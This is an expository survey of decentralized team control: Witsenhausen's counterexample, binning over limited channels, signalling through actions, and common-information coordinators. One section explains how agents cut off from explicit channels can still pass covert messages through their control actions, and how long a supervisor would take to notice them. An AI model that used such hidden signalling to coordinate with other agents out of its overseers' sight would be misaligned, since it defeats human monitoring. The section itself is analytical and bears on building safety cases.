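At the benchmark, the steps are almost flat because effort is lightly penalised. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, study the opposite case, in which the first agent can pump only a little. Moving the water all the way to a fixed level then takes too much pumping. Their simplest policy moves the water a fixed amount $a$ towards the target, whatever the size of the deviation. A starting level of 3 becomes $3-a$ and one of 8 becomes $8-a$, so a graph of $X_1$ against $X_0$ has slope one with a jump at zero. More elaborate policies use several fixed amounts, larger for larger deviations.

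Zhao and colleagues prove that under this policy, the second agent's error falls infinitely fast per unit of effort as effort first rises from zero. This is also true of the best linear policy. They interpret the sloped steps in other people's solutions as a mixture of two policies: fixed levels (slope zero), which make $X_1$ easy to read, and fixed moves (slope one), which save effort. As $k$ rises, the best slope moves from zero towards one.

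### How far behind can linear policies fall?

At the benchmark, the best linear pair has almost six times the cost of the best known policy. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai showed in 1999 that this ratio can be arbitrarily large for other values of $k$ and $\sigma$. Rounding to evenly spaced levels has about the same cost however large $\sigma$ is, since the first agent never moves the water by more than half a step. As $k$ falls, that cost goes to zero, because the spacing has to grow only slowly to keep mistakes rare. A linear policy has to pump nearly all the water away to shrink a wide range of starting levels to the scale of the noise, at a cost of about $k^2\sigma^2$. If the first agent does nothing, the cost is just under 1, so when $k\sigma$ stays at 1 or above, the best linear policy is hardly any better than doing nothing.

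Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, give an example with $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 500$. The best linear pair has a cost of about 1, while evenly spaced levels 9.92 apart have a cost of 0.00089. They also prove that no policy can have a cost below 0.00032 in this case, so the cost of the evenly spaced levels is within a factor of three of the optimum.

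Lower bounds like this one are harder to find than good policies. Witsenhausen's own bound is too weak to be useful when $k$ is small and $\sigma$ is large. Grover and colleagues get a stronger one by noting that noise of variance 1 occasionally behaves like noise of a larger variance. They calculate the least error the team could have with the noisier gauge, multiply it by the chance that the real gauge behaves that badly, and keep the strongest bound this gives. For every $k$ and $\sigma$ they computed, evenly spaced levels, or a simple linear policy where that does better, came within a factor of eight of the lower bound. At the benchmark, this guarantees only that the optimum is above roughly 0.02. The true optimum is probably much nearer 0.167 because the searches agree so closely, though their agreement doesn't prove it.

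They prove a similar result for teams that handle many reservoirs at once, where the first agent sees all the starting levels and chooses all the moves together. Rounding then means moving the list of levels to the nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Such policies stay within a constant factor of the optimum, whatever the number of reservoirs. As that number grows without limit, combinations of linear policies and a coding technique from information theory give a much tighter guarantee, coming within a factor of 1.3.

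### Where linear policies are optimal

The simulations at high $k$ raise the question of whether linear policies ever become exactly optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, settled this in October 2026. For each $\sigma$ they found a threshold $k_c(\sigma)$. If $k$ is at or above it, the best joint policy is linear and there is only one. If $k$ is below it, every optimal policy for the first agent is nonlinear. The threshold is zero for $\sigma \le \tfrac12$, and for larger $\sigma$ it is

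$$k_c(\sigma) = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad \text{where } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1 \text{ and } 0 < q < 1.$$

| $\sigma$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_c(\sigma)$ | 0 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 1.98 | near 2 |

So if the starting level varies no more than half as much as the noise, linear policies are optimal at any price of effort. Otherwise effort has to be expensive. In the linear region, the first agent leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of the deviation, where $\alpha$ is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

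$$k^2(1-\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\alpha^2\sigma^2)^2}.$$

At $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 2$, the first agent removes about 0.04% of the deviation. With this much initial uncertainty, linear policies become optimal only when the penalty on pumping is so high that the first agent hardly pumps.

To prove that linear policies fail below the boundary, Lu and Li change what the agents do on extremely rare runs. With $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 1$, the best linear policy leaves the water almost alone, and the second agent releases about 96% of its reading. For a very large starting level $T$, it misses by about 4% of $T$, which gives the team a loss of about $0.0015\,T^2$. In the new policy, the first agent moves every starting level above $T$ to exactly $1.03\,T$, and the second agent treats any reading near $1.03\,T$ as that level. Most starting levels above $T$ are only just above it, so the move adds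 about $0.0009\,T^2$ to the loss, while the second agent's error nearly disappears. If $T$ is large enough, readings near $1.03\,T$ almost never come from anything else, and the new policy has a lower average loss.

The other half of the proof uses an observation by Wu and Verdú that only the distribution of $X_1$ matters. The cost is $k^2$ times the minimum transport cost from the distribution of $X_0$ to that of $X_1$, plus the second agent's unavoidable error. Gaussian noise blurs the distribution of $X_1$, which limits how much the second agent can gain from distinct levels. Lu and Li show that above the boundary this gain is always smaller than the extra cost of moving the water. This argument starts to work exactly where the rare-run trick stops working, so the proof has no gap.

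In the example with $k = 1$, the trick helps only when $T$ is dozens of standard deviations from the mean. No simulation would sample such a run, which explains why numerical studies often put the boundary in the wrong place. At $\sigma = 1$ the boundary is $k = 1.57$, so linear policies are not optimal at $k = 1$, although the difference may be too small to matter in practice. Telsang and colleagues tested this case and concluded that linear policies are optimal there, after finding that their policy and the best linear one agreed in cost to about seven decimal places. Lu and Li's own computer searches found an improvement at only 39 of the 106 points they tested below the boundary.

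Zhao and colleagues made the opposite mistake. They concluded from simulations with $\sigma^2 = 10$ that linear policies are never optimal at that setting, whatever the weight on effort. Lu and Li's theorem puts the boundary at a weight of about 1.95, above which no policies beat the linear pair. The costs of the competing policies become very close as $k$ rises, so a small numerical error could probably have reversed their order.

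### Optimal policies without a simple description

The benchmark, at $k = 0.2$, lies far below the boundary of 1.98. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal policy exists there, but nobody has found it. Lu and Li prove that it cannot have what mathematicians call a tame description.

A function is tame if its graph can be defined in an "o-minimal" system, an extension of the ordinary arithmetic and ordering of the real numbers in which every definable set of real numbers is a finite collection of points and intervals. Polynomials are tame, and so are functions made of finitely many polynomial pieces, including every staircase with finitely many steps. A sine wave on the whole line is not tame because it crosses zero at infinitely many separate points, and an endless staircase is not tame either.

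A bounded tame function eventually stops oscillating and approaches a limit. Lu and Li look at the ratio $X_1/X_0$ as the starting level grows. Below the boundary, this ratio keeps swinging between a lower and a higher limit under an optimal policy, as it would on an endless staircase whose steps widen in proportion to their distance from zero. An optimal policy therefore cannot be tame, so no formula with finitely many polynomial pieces and no finite neural network built from piecewise linear units can express it exactly.

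The theorem does not rule out simple policies that are almost optimal. Its proof depends entirely on extreme starting levels, which hardly affect the average cost. In the benchmark, the water starts more than 25 units from its target about once in 1.7 million runs. The policy that Kron and colleagues computed is tame because it has finitely many steps, and the theorem does not imply that its cost is far above the optimum. Lu and Li conjecture that the lack of a tame description makes the exact optimum and its cost hard to find.

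### Longer chains

With three or more agents, those in the middle have to read a signal and send one with the same action. Zhu and Başar studied such chains in November 2026. The first agent sees the starting level exactly. Each later agent sees only a noisy reading of the water level its predecessor left, and doesn't know the earlier readings. The team is penalized for the effort of every agent but the last, and for the final error. If each agent knew everything its predecessors knew, the total penalty would be zero, as in the two-agent case.

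Zhu and Başar require every agent except the last to use a linear policy. This keeps the distribution of the water Gaussian along the chain, so later agents need to consider only its variance, and the best linear policies can be calculated with one number per stage. A middle agent should never remove a larger share of its reading than the share due to the water rather than to noise. With nonlinear policies, later agents need to consider more than the variance, because agents can also use the shape of the distribution to signal.

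For three agents at the benchmark values, with noise of variance 1 at both gauges, they found three locally best linear policies:

| Policy | First agent's effort | Second agent's effort | Final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: both agents pump | 0.2416 | 0.1680 | 0.4915 | 0.9011 |
| Cancel: the first agent does nearly everything | 0.9088 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 0.958 |
| Defer: both leave nearly everything to the last agent | 0.0024 | 0.0023 | 0.9533 | 0.958 |

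In the relay, the first agent removes about half the deviation and the second removes three quarters of what it reads. Because the cost of effort is quadratic, two moderate moves cost less than one large one. But the relay is best only when the variance of the starting level is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Cancelling is best below that range, and deferring is best above it. The best policy changes abruptly at each end, so a small error in estimating the variance can lead the team to choose a very different division of labour. Doubling the noise at the first gauge raises the relay's cost to 0.9986, which is worse than doing nothing.

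Adding agents does little to improve linear policies when the initial variance is large. Zhu and Başar prove that, for a chain of any fixed length, the cost of the best linear policy approaches the cost of leaving everything to the last agent as the initial variance grows.

They do not construct a nonlinear policy for three agents, but the two-agent solution already provides one. If the middle agent does nothing, the last agent sees the first agent's chosen level through noise of variance 1, as in the original problem. The chain can therefore achieve a cost of about 0.167, compared with 0.901 for the linear relay. The cost might be lower still if the middle agent did some of the pumping, but Zhu and Başar's only lower bound for the chain is zero, so how much lower is unknown.

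## How much can a limited message add, and can actions carry the message?

In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the first agent can inform the second only by moving the water. After a symposium at MIT in November 2009, the control theorist John Doyle objected that this restriction may make the problem artificially hard. With a fast, unlimited and error-free channel, the second agent would learn the starting level, and linear policies would be optimal again. Grover and Sahai (2010) set out to answer this objection in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*

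Grover and Sahai reply that no real channel has unlimited capacity or perfect reliability. Martins had already studied the counterexample with a noisy channel added and concluded that optimal policies were still hard to find. In some cases, a nonlinear policy that ignores the channel does better than linear policies that use it.

Doyle also doubted the Gaussian noise and the quadratic average cost. Rotkowitz had shown that linear policies are optimal for the same two agents if the team minimises the worst ratio of its cost to the size of the disturbances. Grover and Sahai object that engineers usually know roughly how large the noise gets, and this ratio ignores that. Suppose the gauge's error always stays below $\sqrt3$, the starting level can be anything, and the team judges a policy by its worst-case cost. A linear first agent can't remove any fixed fraction of the deviation, because the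 effort would have no upper limit. It has to do nothing, the second agent releases whatever the gauge reads, and the worst-case cost is 3. If the first agent instead rounds the water to levels $2\sqrt3$ apart, it never moves the water by more than $\sqrt3$ and the second agent never picks the wrong level. The cost is then at most $3k^2$, or 0.12 at $k = 0.2$, so signalling can help even when the team doesn't judge policies by their average cost.

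### Which bits to send

A companion paper, *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (Grover and Sahai, 2010), gives the agents a limited channel. The first agent sees the starting level, pumps, and sends $R$ bits, which arrive without error. The second agent sees the message and the usual noisy reading.

To work out what the message should contain, they write the water level in binary. Take a level of 5.75, which is 101.11. Noise of about one unit scrambles the ones digit and everything after it, but the second agent can still read the first two digits, 10, from its gauge. (The model simplifies the arithmetic so that noise flips digits without any carrying.)

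Suppose the channel carries two bits. The first agent should send the two largest digits that the noise hides, the 1 just before the point and the 1 just after it. Only the quarters digit remains hidden, and the first agent sets it to zero by pumping out 0.25. The second agent now knows that the water stands at exactly 101.10, or 5.5.

Sending the two leading digits would waste the channel, since the second agent already knows them. The first agent would then have to clear all three hidden digits by pumping, moving the water by 1.75, seven times as far. A linear message has roughly the same flaw, because most of the accuracy of a scaled copy of the level goes to the leading digits. Sending them is useful only when the starting level varies less than the noise, so that the noise hides them too.

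### Binning

With real numbers instead of binary digits, the same idea becomes a method called binning. It works like this for a two-bit channel:

1. The agents agree on evenly spaced levels, say 2 units apart, and label them 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with label 0 at the target.
2. The first agent moves the water to the nearest level and sends that level's label.
3. The second agent considers only levels with that label, and picks the one nearest its reading.

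If the water starts at 10.7, the first agent pumps out 0.7 to reach the level at 10, which has label 1. Suppose the second agent's gauge is off by 2.1 and reads 7.9. Without a message, the second agent would pick the level at 8. But label 1 belongs to the levels at −6, 2, 10 and 18, and the nearest of those to 7.9 is 10. Levels with the same label are 8 units apart, so the second agent makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 4, which happens about once in 16,000 runs.

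The label alone gives almost no information about where the water is, and the gauge can't separate levels only 2 units apart, but together they identify the level. Martins's policies use the channel less efficiently because they round the water to fixed levels but send a linear copy of the state, so the two paths carry much of the same information. If the channel is about as accurate as the gauge, the copy adds little more than a second gauge would. Grover and Sahai show that the cost of this approach, divided by the cost of binning, grows without limit as the starting level becomes more variable and the channel's power grows with it.

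### What each bit is worth

At the benchmark from the last section ($k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$), binning with the best even spacing gives these costs:

| Bits sent | Distance between levels | Distance between levels with the same label | Effort | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.154 | 0.031 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 3.85 | 7.7 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 0.0147 | 0.0019 | 0.017 |
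| 3 | 1.14 | 9.1 | 0.0043 | 0.0004 | 0.0048 |

Each bit divides the cost by a little more than three, so the first bit reduces it the most, by 0.13, while the third reduces it by only 0.012.

Grover and Sahai prove that no policy can improve on this rate by much. Let $P$ be the first agent's average squared move. The noisy gauge can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + (\sigma+\sqrt P)^2)$ bits about the water, and the channel adds $R$. Information theory limits how accurately anyone can reconstruct a Gaussian quantity from a given number of bits, so the second agent's average squared error about the *starting* level is at least

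$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}}{(\sigma+\sqrt P)^2+1}.$$

The second agent actually needs the level after pumping, which typically differs from the starting level by $\sqrt P$. This lets it off part of the error, and the total cost is at least

$$L = \min_{P \ge 0}\; k^2P + \big(\max(0,\ \sqrt\kappa-\sqrt P)\big)^2.$$

The factor $2^{-2R}$ means that each extra bit divides $\kappa$ by four if the effort stays the same.

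For teams that handle a very large number of reservoirs together, with $R$ bits for each, Grover and Sahai prove that the optimal cost lies between $L$ and $64L$ for every $k$, $\sigma$ and $R$. Binning, or simpler policies in some cases, keeps the cost within $64L$. When they computed the ratio of this cost to $L$ numerically, it stayed below 8.

The result for a single reservoir is weaker. Binning is within a constant factor of optimal for any fixed $R$, but the proven constant grows without limit as $R$ increases. One reason is that as the other costs shrink, the team has to make mistakes rarer too, so it has to move levels with the same label further apart. This is why each bit in the table divides the cost by about 3.4 instead of four. A team with many reservoirs can avoid the problem by coding across all of them at once.

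The same model describes a single controller with limited memory. The $R$ bits are then what the controller can store for later use, and it should store what it won't be able to see later.

### When actions carry information better than messages

People who work together often inform each other without speaking. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of two partners carrying a table, one of whom is about to back into an obstacle. The other can call out a warning or steer the partner away by pushing on the table.

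Control theorists call the warning explicit communication and the push implicit communication. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (Chen and Gündüz, 2025) defines an explicit channel as one that exists only to carry messages. An implicit channel is a system that has another purpose, such as a reservoir whose level the agents have to control, but also carries information to anyone watching it.

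Grover and Sahai report that implicit communication, in which actions carry the message, can outperform several explicit designs by an arbitrarily large factor, even when both channels are noisy and effort on each is weighted equally. An agent that moves the water can first change the level to one that is easy to describe, instead of having to describe whatever level it finds. For example, lowering the level from 10.7 to exactly 10 takes less effort than describing 10.7 accurately.

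Signalling through actions brings nothing when a perfect explicit channel is faster than the system itself, because the team is then partially nested.

A team with no explicit channel can still gain by coding its actions over a long series of reservoirs. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) gives a recent example, in which the first agent handles the reservoirs in order, without seeing later starting levels, and the second waits for all the readings before acting. When the starting levels have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.15, moving each reservoir to one of two levels takes an average squared move of at least 0.363, and the second agent still makes some mistakes. Pumping everything away removes all error but takes an average squared move of 1. The new method removes all error with 0.383. It needs 0.501 when the noise variance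 is 0.3, and gives no benefit once the noise variance reaches about 0.65.

This method causes a delay, because the second agent can't correct the first reservoir until it has seen the last. The zero is also a limit that the team approaches as the series grows. With Gaussian noise and any finite series, the second agent can still misread the levels and get the answer wrong.

### The controlled system as a channel

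The first agent can use its actions to send a message about something else as well as to make the water level easier to read. Grover, Wagner and Sahai (2013), in *Information embedding and the triple role of control*, study an agent whose actions have to keep effort low, make the state readable and carry a separate message. If the noise has variance 1, reliably sending $R$ bits per reservoir takes an average squared move of at least $2^{2R}-1$. One bit takes 3 and two bits take 15, but a tenth of a bit takes only 0.15. Sending a message more slowly therefore takes less total effort.

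Chen and Gündüz calculate how much a controller can send while still doing its job. In their model, a controller keeps a noisy linear system near a target, and a receiver watches the state. If the controller did nothing but control, its lowest average cost would be $J^*$. Now allow it an extra cost of $V$. When both parties see the state exactly and the system has one dimension, the controller can reliably send up to

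$$C(V) = \frac12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{V}{J^* + G\Psi/B^2}\right)$$

bits per step, where $\Psi$ is the variance of the noise, $G$ is the price of effort and $B$ is how strongly an action moves the state.

The best way to send a message through actions is for the controller to compute the action it would have taken anyway and add a small Gaussian signal that carries the message. The receiver knows the control policy, so it can subtract the movement due to control, leaving the signal plus noise. Engineers can therefore design the controller and the code separately.

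Suppose a reservoir gains or loses a random amount with variance 1 each day. The controller's daily cost is the square of the level's deviation from its target plus the square of the amount pumped, and the minimum average cost $J^*$ is about 1.62. The controller can send one bit every 225 days if it accepts a cost 1% above this minimum, one every 23 days at 10% above, and about one every three days at double the minimum. Giving pumping more weight in the cost lowers the rate, so no one-dimensional system of this kind can carry more than about 0.07 bits per step at a 10% overhead.

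Actions can carry much more information in systems with several dimensions. If the controller can push the state in some visible direction without any penalty in the control objective, the formula gives an infinite capacity. If the parties observe the state with noise, Chen and Gündüz have only a lower bound on the capacity, and control and coding can no longer be separated.

### A leader that signals its goal

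The message in that model is unrelated to the control task. *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) studies a leader and a follower who jointly steer a system to a target state that only the leader knows. The message is that target, which is the only thing the team needs to share. Both agents see the current state exactly, and they have no explicit communication channel.

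At each step, both agents steer towards the follower's current estimate of the target, which starts at the average of all possible targets. The leader adds a signal proportional to the error in that estimate. Both agents then see the new state and subtract the part they could have predicted, and the follower uses what is left to improve its estimate. The leader can do the same calculation, so it always knows the follower's remaining error and signals only that.

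Suppose that in a one-dimensional system the target has variance 5, and the noise and the leader's signal each have variance 0.1. The variance of the follower's error then halves at every step and falls to 0.005 after ten steps. Chen and Gündüz prove that the error variance shrinks geometrically whenever the leader can push the state in every direction and keeps the signal above some fixed strength. If the leader can push in only some directions, it sends different parts of the error in turn, and the follower still learns the whole target.

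The tests used two four-dimensional systems with three targets each, and results were averaged over 50 runs. In the first system, the leader could reach the target alone, but this typically cost more than twice the lower bound, which is the cost when the follower knows the target from the start. With signalling, the cost was close to the bound. In the second system, the leader needed the follower's help. Without communication, the agents stayed far from the target throughout, but with signalling the cost was again close to the bound.

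A simple rule that started with a strong signal and weakened it by 12% each step let the follower learn the target sooner than the optimised schedule did. But the simple rule performed worse overall, because the signal also disturbs the system.

These results depend on both agents seeing the same state exactly. If each had its own noisy view, the leader could no longer work out what the follower believed. Chen and Gündüz leave that case open.

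### Restricting messages does not isolate agents

A supervisor who closes the channel between two agents stops only their explicit communication. If one agent can observe the effects of another's actions, those effects can carry messages. Under the capacity formula, any positive allowance $V$ gives a positive rate, so over a long enough run the agents can send a message of any length.

Doubling the variance of the system's noise roughly halves the rate for a small fixed allowance, but it also doubles $J^*$. So if the supervisor tolerates a fixed *percentage* of extra cost, the allowance doubles too and the rate does not change.

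The signal is also hard to spot. In the reservoir with a 10% allowance, a supervisor who saw only the water level would find its random movements about 6% more variable than expected. It would take nearly 5,000 days to distinguish this from chance with reasonable confidence (three standard errors), and by then the controller could have sent about 200 bits. A supervisor who also saw each action and knew the optimal policy could find the signal at once by subtracting the optimal action from the actual one. But this works only if the supervisor knows everything the proper action depends on, and in the leader's case that includes a target only the leader knows. Even a leader that added no signal and just steered towards the true target would reveal something about it.

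The agents need a shared code, and the receiver has to know the sender's policy well enough to subtract its ordinary actions. Chen and Gündüz build both into their agents in advance. Agents built independently would first have to learn a code, and the capacity theorem does not bound how long that would take. Still, if a safety case relies on agents being unable to coordinate, what they can observe of one another's effects has to be limited as well as what they can send.

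## What does a coordinator need to tell the agents?

Agents can take instructions from a coordinator, such as a dispatcher or a central server, as well as sending one another messages. The coordinator's usefulness depends on what it knows. If it knows only what every agent already knows, the agents can work out its instructions for themselves, provided they have agreed in advance how to calculate them. If it also knows some agent's private data, a single bit from it can make a large difference.

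The first half of this answer comes from the common-information approach, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) set out in general form in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier variants for particular patterns of sharing, such as pooling the team's data at regular intervals.

### A game that depends on one bit

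Two agents each toss a fair coin in private and record a 0 or a 1. Each then picks 0 or 1. If both recorded a 1, they win by picking different numbers. In the other three cases, they win by picking the same number. (In the language of logic, the XOR of their actions has to equal the AND of their bits.)

A coordinator that sees neither coin can't know which number an agent should pick, but it can give each agent a rule for turning its private bit into an action. Nayyar and colleagues call such a rule a prescription. An agent with one private bit has four possible prescriptions: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy the bit, or flip it. With two agents, the coordinator has 16 pairs of prescriptions to choose from.

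None of the 16 pairs wins in every case. To win in all three cases where at least one bit is 0, both agents have to pick the same number whatever their own bits are, and then they lose when both bits are 1. Eight of the pairs win in three cases and the other eight in only one, so the best the team can do is win 3/4 of the time. Using a shared coin to choose between pairs doesn't help, because it only averages results that never exceed 3/4. (Physicists know this as the CHSH game. Agents who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% of the time.)

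The coordinator can still choose which case the team loses:

| Bits in the losing case | Agent 1's prescription | Agent 2's prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Copy | Flip |
| 0 and 1 | Always 0 | Copy |
| 1 and 0 | Copy | Always 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Always 0 | Always 0 |

Each row has a twin in which both agents reverse their choices, which makes eight pairs.

This choice makes safety a different requirement from optimal action. If a loss does harm only when both bits are 1, the agents can prevent the harm without exchanging messages by using any of the first three rows. They need a message only if they must never lose.

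One bit is then enough for the team to win every time. Agent 1 sends its bit to agent 2, which makes the bit common information, so the coordinator sees it too. If the bit is 0, the coordinator prescribes "always 0" to both agents. If it is 1, the coordinator prescribes "always 0" to agent 1 and "copy" to agent 2.

The example also shows how common information simplifies the search for a policy. With the message, agent 1 has four possible policies and agent 2 has 16, so there are 64 joint policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the message separately. For each value, agent 1 has no private information left and can only pick 0 or 1, while agent 2 has four possible prescriptions. The coordinator therefore compares eight pairs for each value, or 16 in all. In Nayyar and colleagues' example, each agent has a private bit and both see a third bit. A direct search covers 256 joint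 policies, but the coordinator compares only 32 pairs of prescriptions.

### What the coordinator does over several steps

Nayyar and colleagues extend this idea to teams that act repeatedly. Each agent has a current observation, a local memory, and access to a memory shared by all agents. After acting, it copies some of its data to the shared memory according to a fixed rule. For example, agents might share everything after a delay, only their actions, or nothing. An agent may forget what was in its local memory, but the shared memory keeps everything copied to it.

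The coordinator sees only the shared memory. At each step:

1. It forms a belief, which gives the probability of every combination of the state and the agents' private data.
2. It chooses a prescription for each agent, based on this belief.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its own observation and local memory, and acts.
4. The agents add new data to the shared memory. The coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule, taking into account the prescriptions it gave.

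The belief has to include private data because the agents' actions depend on them. In symbols, if $X_t$ is the state, $Y_t$ and $M_t$ are all the agents' observations and local memories, $C_t$ is the shared memory and $\Gamma_t$ is the set of prescriptions at step $t$, the belief is

$$\Pi_t = P(X_t, Y_t, M_t \mid C_t, \Gamma_1, \dots, \Gamma_{t-1}).$$

The coordinator is now a single controller with perfect memory whose "actions" are sets of prescriptions. It can plan backwards from the last step, as any such controller can, by solving

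$$V_t(\pi) = \min_{\gamma}\, E\big[\ell(X_t, U_t) + V_{t+1}(\Pi_{t+1}) \,\big|\, \Pi_t = \pi,\ \Gamma_t = \gamma\big],$$

where $U_t$ is the joint action, $\ell$ is the cost of one step, and $V_t(\pi)$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. At the last step, the term $V_{t+1}$ is zero.

A small change to the coin game shows how this works. Before the game, agent 1 looks at its bit and decides whether to press a button. Both agents see whether the button is pressed. A win adds 1 to the payoff, and pressing the button subtracts $c$.

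Working backwards, let $p$ be the probability that agent 1's bit is 1, given what both agents have seen. The team can choose which case to lose, so it picks the least likely one and wins with probability

$$1 - \tfrac12\min(p,\ 1-p).$$

If the coordinator's first prescription is "never press", $p$ stays at 1/2 and the team wins 3/4 of the time. If it is "press when the bit is 1", everyone learns the bit and the team always wins, at an average cost of $c/2$. This signal is worth sending if $c$ is less than 1/2. Under "always press", the average cost would be $c$ and the press would reveal nothing. The choice of prescription determines how much each action reveals, so the calculation automatically accounts for both the cost and the benefit of signalling.

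Agents who improve their policies one at a time can miss this solution. If agent 2 ignores the button, agent 1 has no reason to press it, and if agent 1 never presses it, agent 2 has no reason to watch it. Never pressing is therefore part of a person-by-person optimal policy, even when the penalty for pressing is almost zero. The coordinator finds the better solution because it plans for both agents together.

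Planning is easier when the belief does not depend on past prescriptions. Liu and colleagues use the common-information framework to study agents that learn what to communicate, and they design their algorithms around cases where the belief has this property.

### Why the coordinator can be imaginary

The coordinator doesn't need to tell the agents anything, because every agent has all the information the coordinator uses. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis give the argument step by step in their 2010 conference paper, *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures*. At the first step, all the agents have the same common information, so each can compute the prescriptions for the whole team and apply its own. At the second step, each agent reads the new shared data and combines it with the first prescriptions, which it remembers or can recompute, to work out the second set. The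 agents can continue like this until the end. Each one always knows what rule the others are following, but not the private data they apply it to.

Conversely, once the common information is fixed, any joint policy reduces to a set of functions from private data to actions, which a coordinator could have prescribed. A team can therefore achieve the same objective values with or without a coordinator, so the coordinator's best plan is team-optimal.

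For this to work, the agents need a shared rule for breaking ties as well as the usual shared model of the problem. In the coin game without messages, "both always pick 0" and "both always pick 1" are equally good plans. If agent 1 follows the first and agent 2 the second, each has solved the problem correctly, but they win only 1/4 of the time. If each agent independently picks one of the eight best plans at random and plays its own part, they win half the time, which is no better than tossing coins.

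The shared data must also be known to both agents. Suppose noise flips agent 1's message with probability 0.1. Agent 1 knows which bit it sent and agent 2 knows which bit it received, but neither knows what the other has, so the bit is no longer common information. The message is still useful. If agent 1 always picks 0 and agent 2 picks 1 only when both the received bit and its own bit are 1, they win 95% of the time, the best possible with this much noise. But the coordinator cannot see either version of the bit, so it has to choose one pair of prescriptions for all cases.

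A real coordinator may still be useful for agents that can't store the shared data or do the calculations, but prescriptions can be long. If an agent has five private bits and a yes-or-no decision to make, its prescription must cover 32 cases, which takes 32 bits. The agent could instead send its five bits to the coordinator and receive a one-bit instruction, for a total of six bits. Prescriptions are most useful when the agent has to act before there is time for this exchange.

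### A long-standing mistake about delays

The approach grew out of a problem that Witsenhausen raised in 1971. In a team with $n$-step delayed sharing, every agent learns what the others observed and did, but only $n$ steps later. The common information keeps growing, so theorists wanted a summary of fixed size. Witsenhausen asserted, without proof, that the agents could replace the common information with a belief about the state $n$ steps ago, so that each agent would need only this belief and its own recent data.

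In 1978, Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand proved that the assertion is true for a delay of one step and false for longer delays, as Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011) recount in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*. Their counterexample has a two-step delay and can be described as another reservoir.

Two streams change the water level by $a$ and $b$, which are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. An early agent knows only $b$ and releases $u$. A late agent then releases $w$. The team's cost is

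$$\tfrac12 E\big[(a+b-u-w)^2 + w^2\big],$$

so it pays for the water left over and for the late agent's effort, but not for the early agent's. By the time the late agent acts, delayed sharing has given it both $a$ and $b$. It has not yet received a report of $u$.

If the late agent knows the early agent's policy, it can work out $u$ from $b$. It should then release half of what remains, which leaves a cost of $(a+b-u)^2/4$. The early agent should therefore release its best estimate of $a+b$. Because of the covariance, its best estimate of $a$ is $b/2$, so it releases $1.5b$. The estimation error has variance 0.75, so the expected cost is $0.75/4$, or 0.1875.

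Witsenhausen's summary makes this policy impossible. The state two steps before the late agent acts contains only the total, $a+b$, and so do the late agent's readings. The summary therefore discards the separate value of $b$, which no longer matters for the water level but is the only clue to what the early agent did. With just the total, the best policy is for the early agent to release $1.2b$ and the late agent to release $0.2(a+b)$, and the cost rises to 0.3.

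This problem does not arise with a one-step delay, because every past action is already common information. With longer delays, each agent has taken some actions that the others have not yet seen. In 1979, Barry Kurtaran proposed a summary that adds a belief about these actions. Nayyar and colleagues consider Kurtaran's proof incomplete because it covers only the last step in full. They could neither repair it nor find a counterexample.

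Their own solution uses the imaginary coordinator and gives two correct summaries. One is the coordinator's belief about the state and everyone's private data. The other keeps Witsenhausen's belief about the state $n$ steps ago and adds a record of the rules the agents followed during the last $n-1$ steps. The record fills in each rule with the common information and leaves open only the parts that depend on private data. In the reservoir, the late agent learns from this record exactly how much the early agent released. The agents therefore need common information to predict one another as well as to estimate the state. Rules from before the last $n-1$ steps no longer matter, because everyone has seen their results.

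However, this solution requires searching over functions instead of actions. With binary observations and actions, an agent has four possible prescriptions at each step if the delay is one step, 256 if it is two, and about 4.3 billion if it is three.

### A manager who sees everything

Malikopoulos tries to avoid the search over functions by replacing the coordinator with an imagined manager who sees all the common information and every member's private data. The manager's belief about the state does not depend on the team's policies, so the manager can plan by choosing actions directly. This part is standard and correct. Malikopoulos then claims that if each member solves its own problem with the other members' policies fixed, it arrives at the same solution as the manager, in which case the team would need no central intervention.

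That cannot be true in general, because it would mean that private information never makes a team do worse. In the coin game, a manager who sees both bits can win every time, but the members can win only 3/4 of the time without a message.

The paper's own example, taken from Varaiya and Walrand, also contradicts the claim. A manager who sees everything knows both $a$ and $b$ when the early agent acts, so it would have the early agent release $a+b$ and the late agent release nothing, at a cost of zero. The members cannot get the cost below 0.1875 because the early agent does not know $a$. The contradiction is easy to miss because the paper's worked solution gives the manager only $b$ at that step. That solution is right for a coordinator choosing the early agent's rule, but it does not test the claim about a manager with everyone's data.

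The printed policies also do not match the stated covariance. Malikopoulos gives the early release as $b/2$ and the late one as $(a+b)/2 - b/4$. These would be optimal if the covariance were −0.5, but the paper states it as 0.5. The costs under both values are:

| Policy | Covariance 0.5 | Covariance −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best if the late agent keeps only the total | 0.300 | 0.214 |
| Best if the late agent keeps $a$ and $b$ | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
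| Policies printed in the paper | 0.4375 | 0.1875 |
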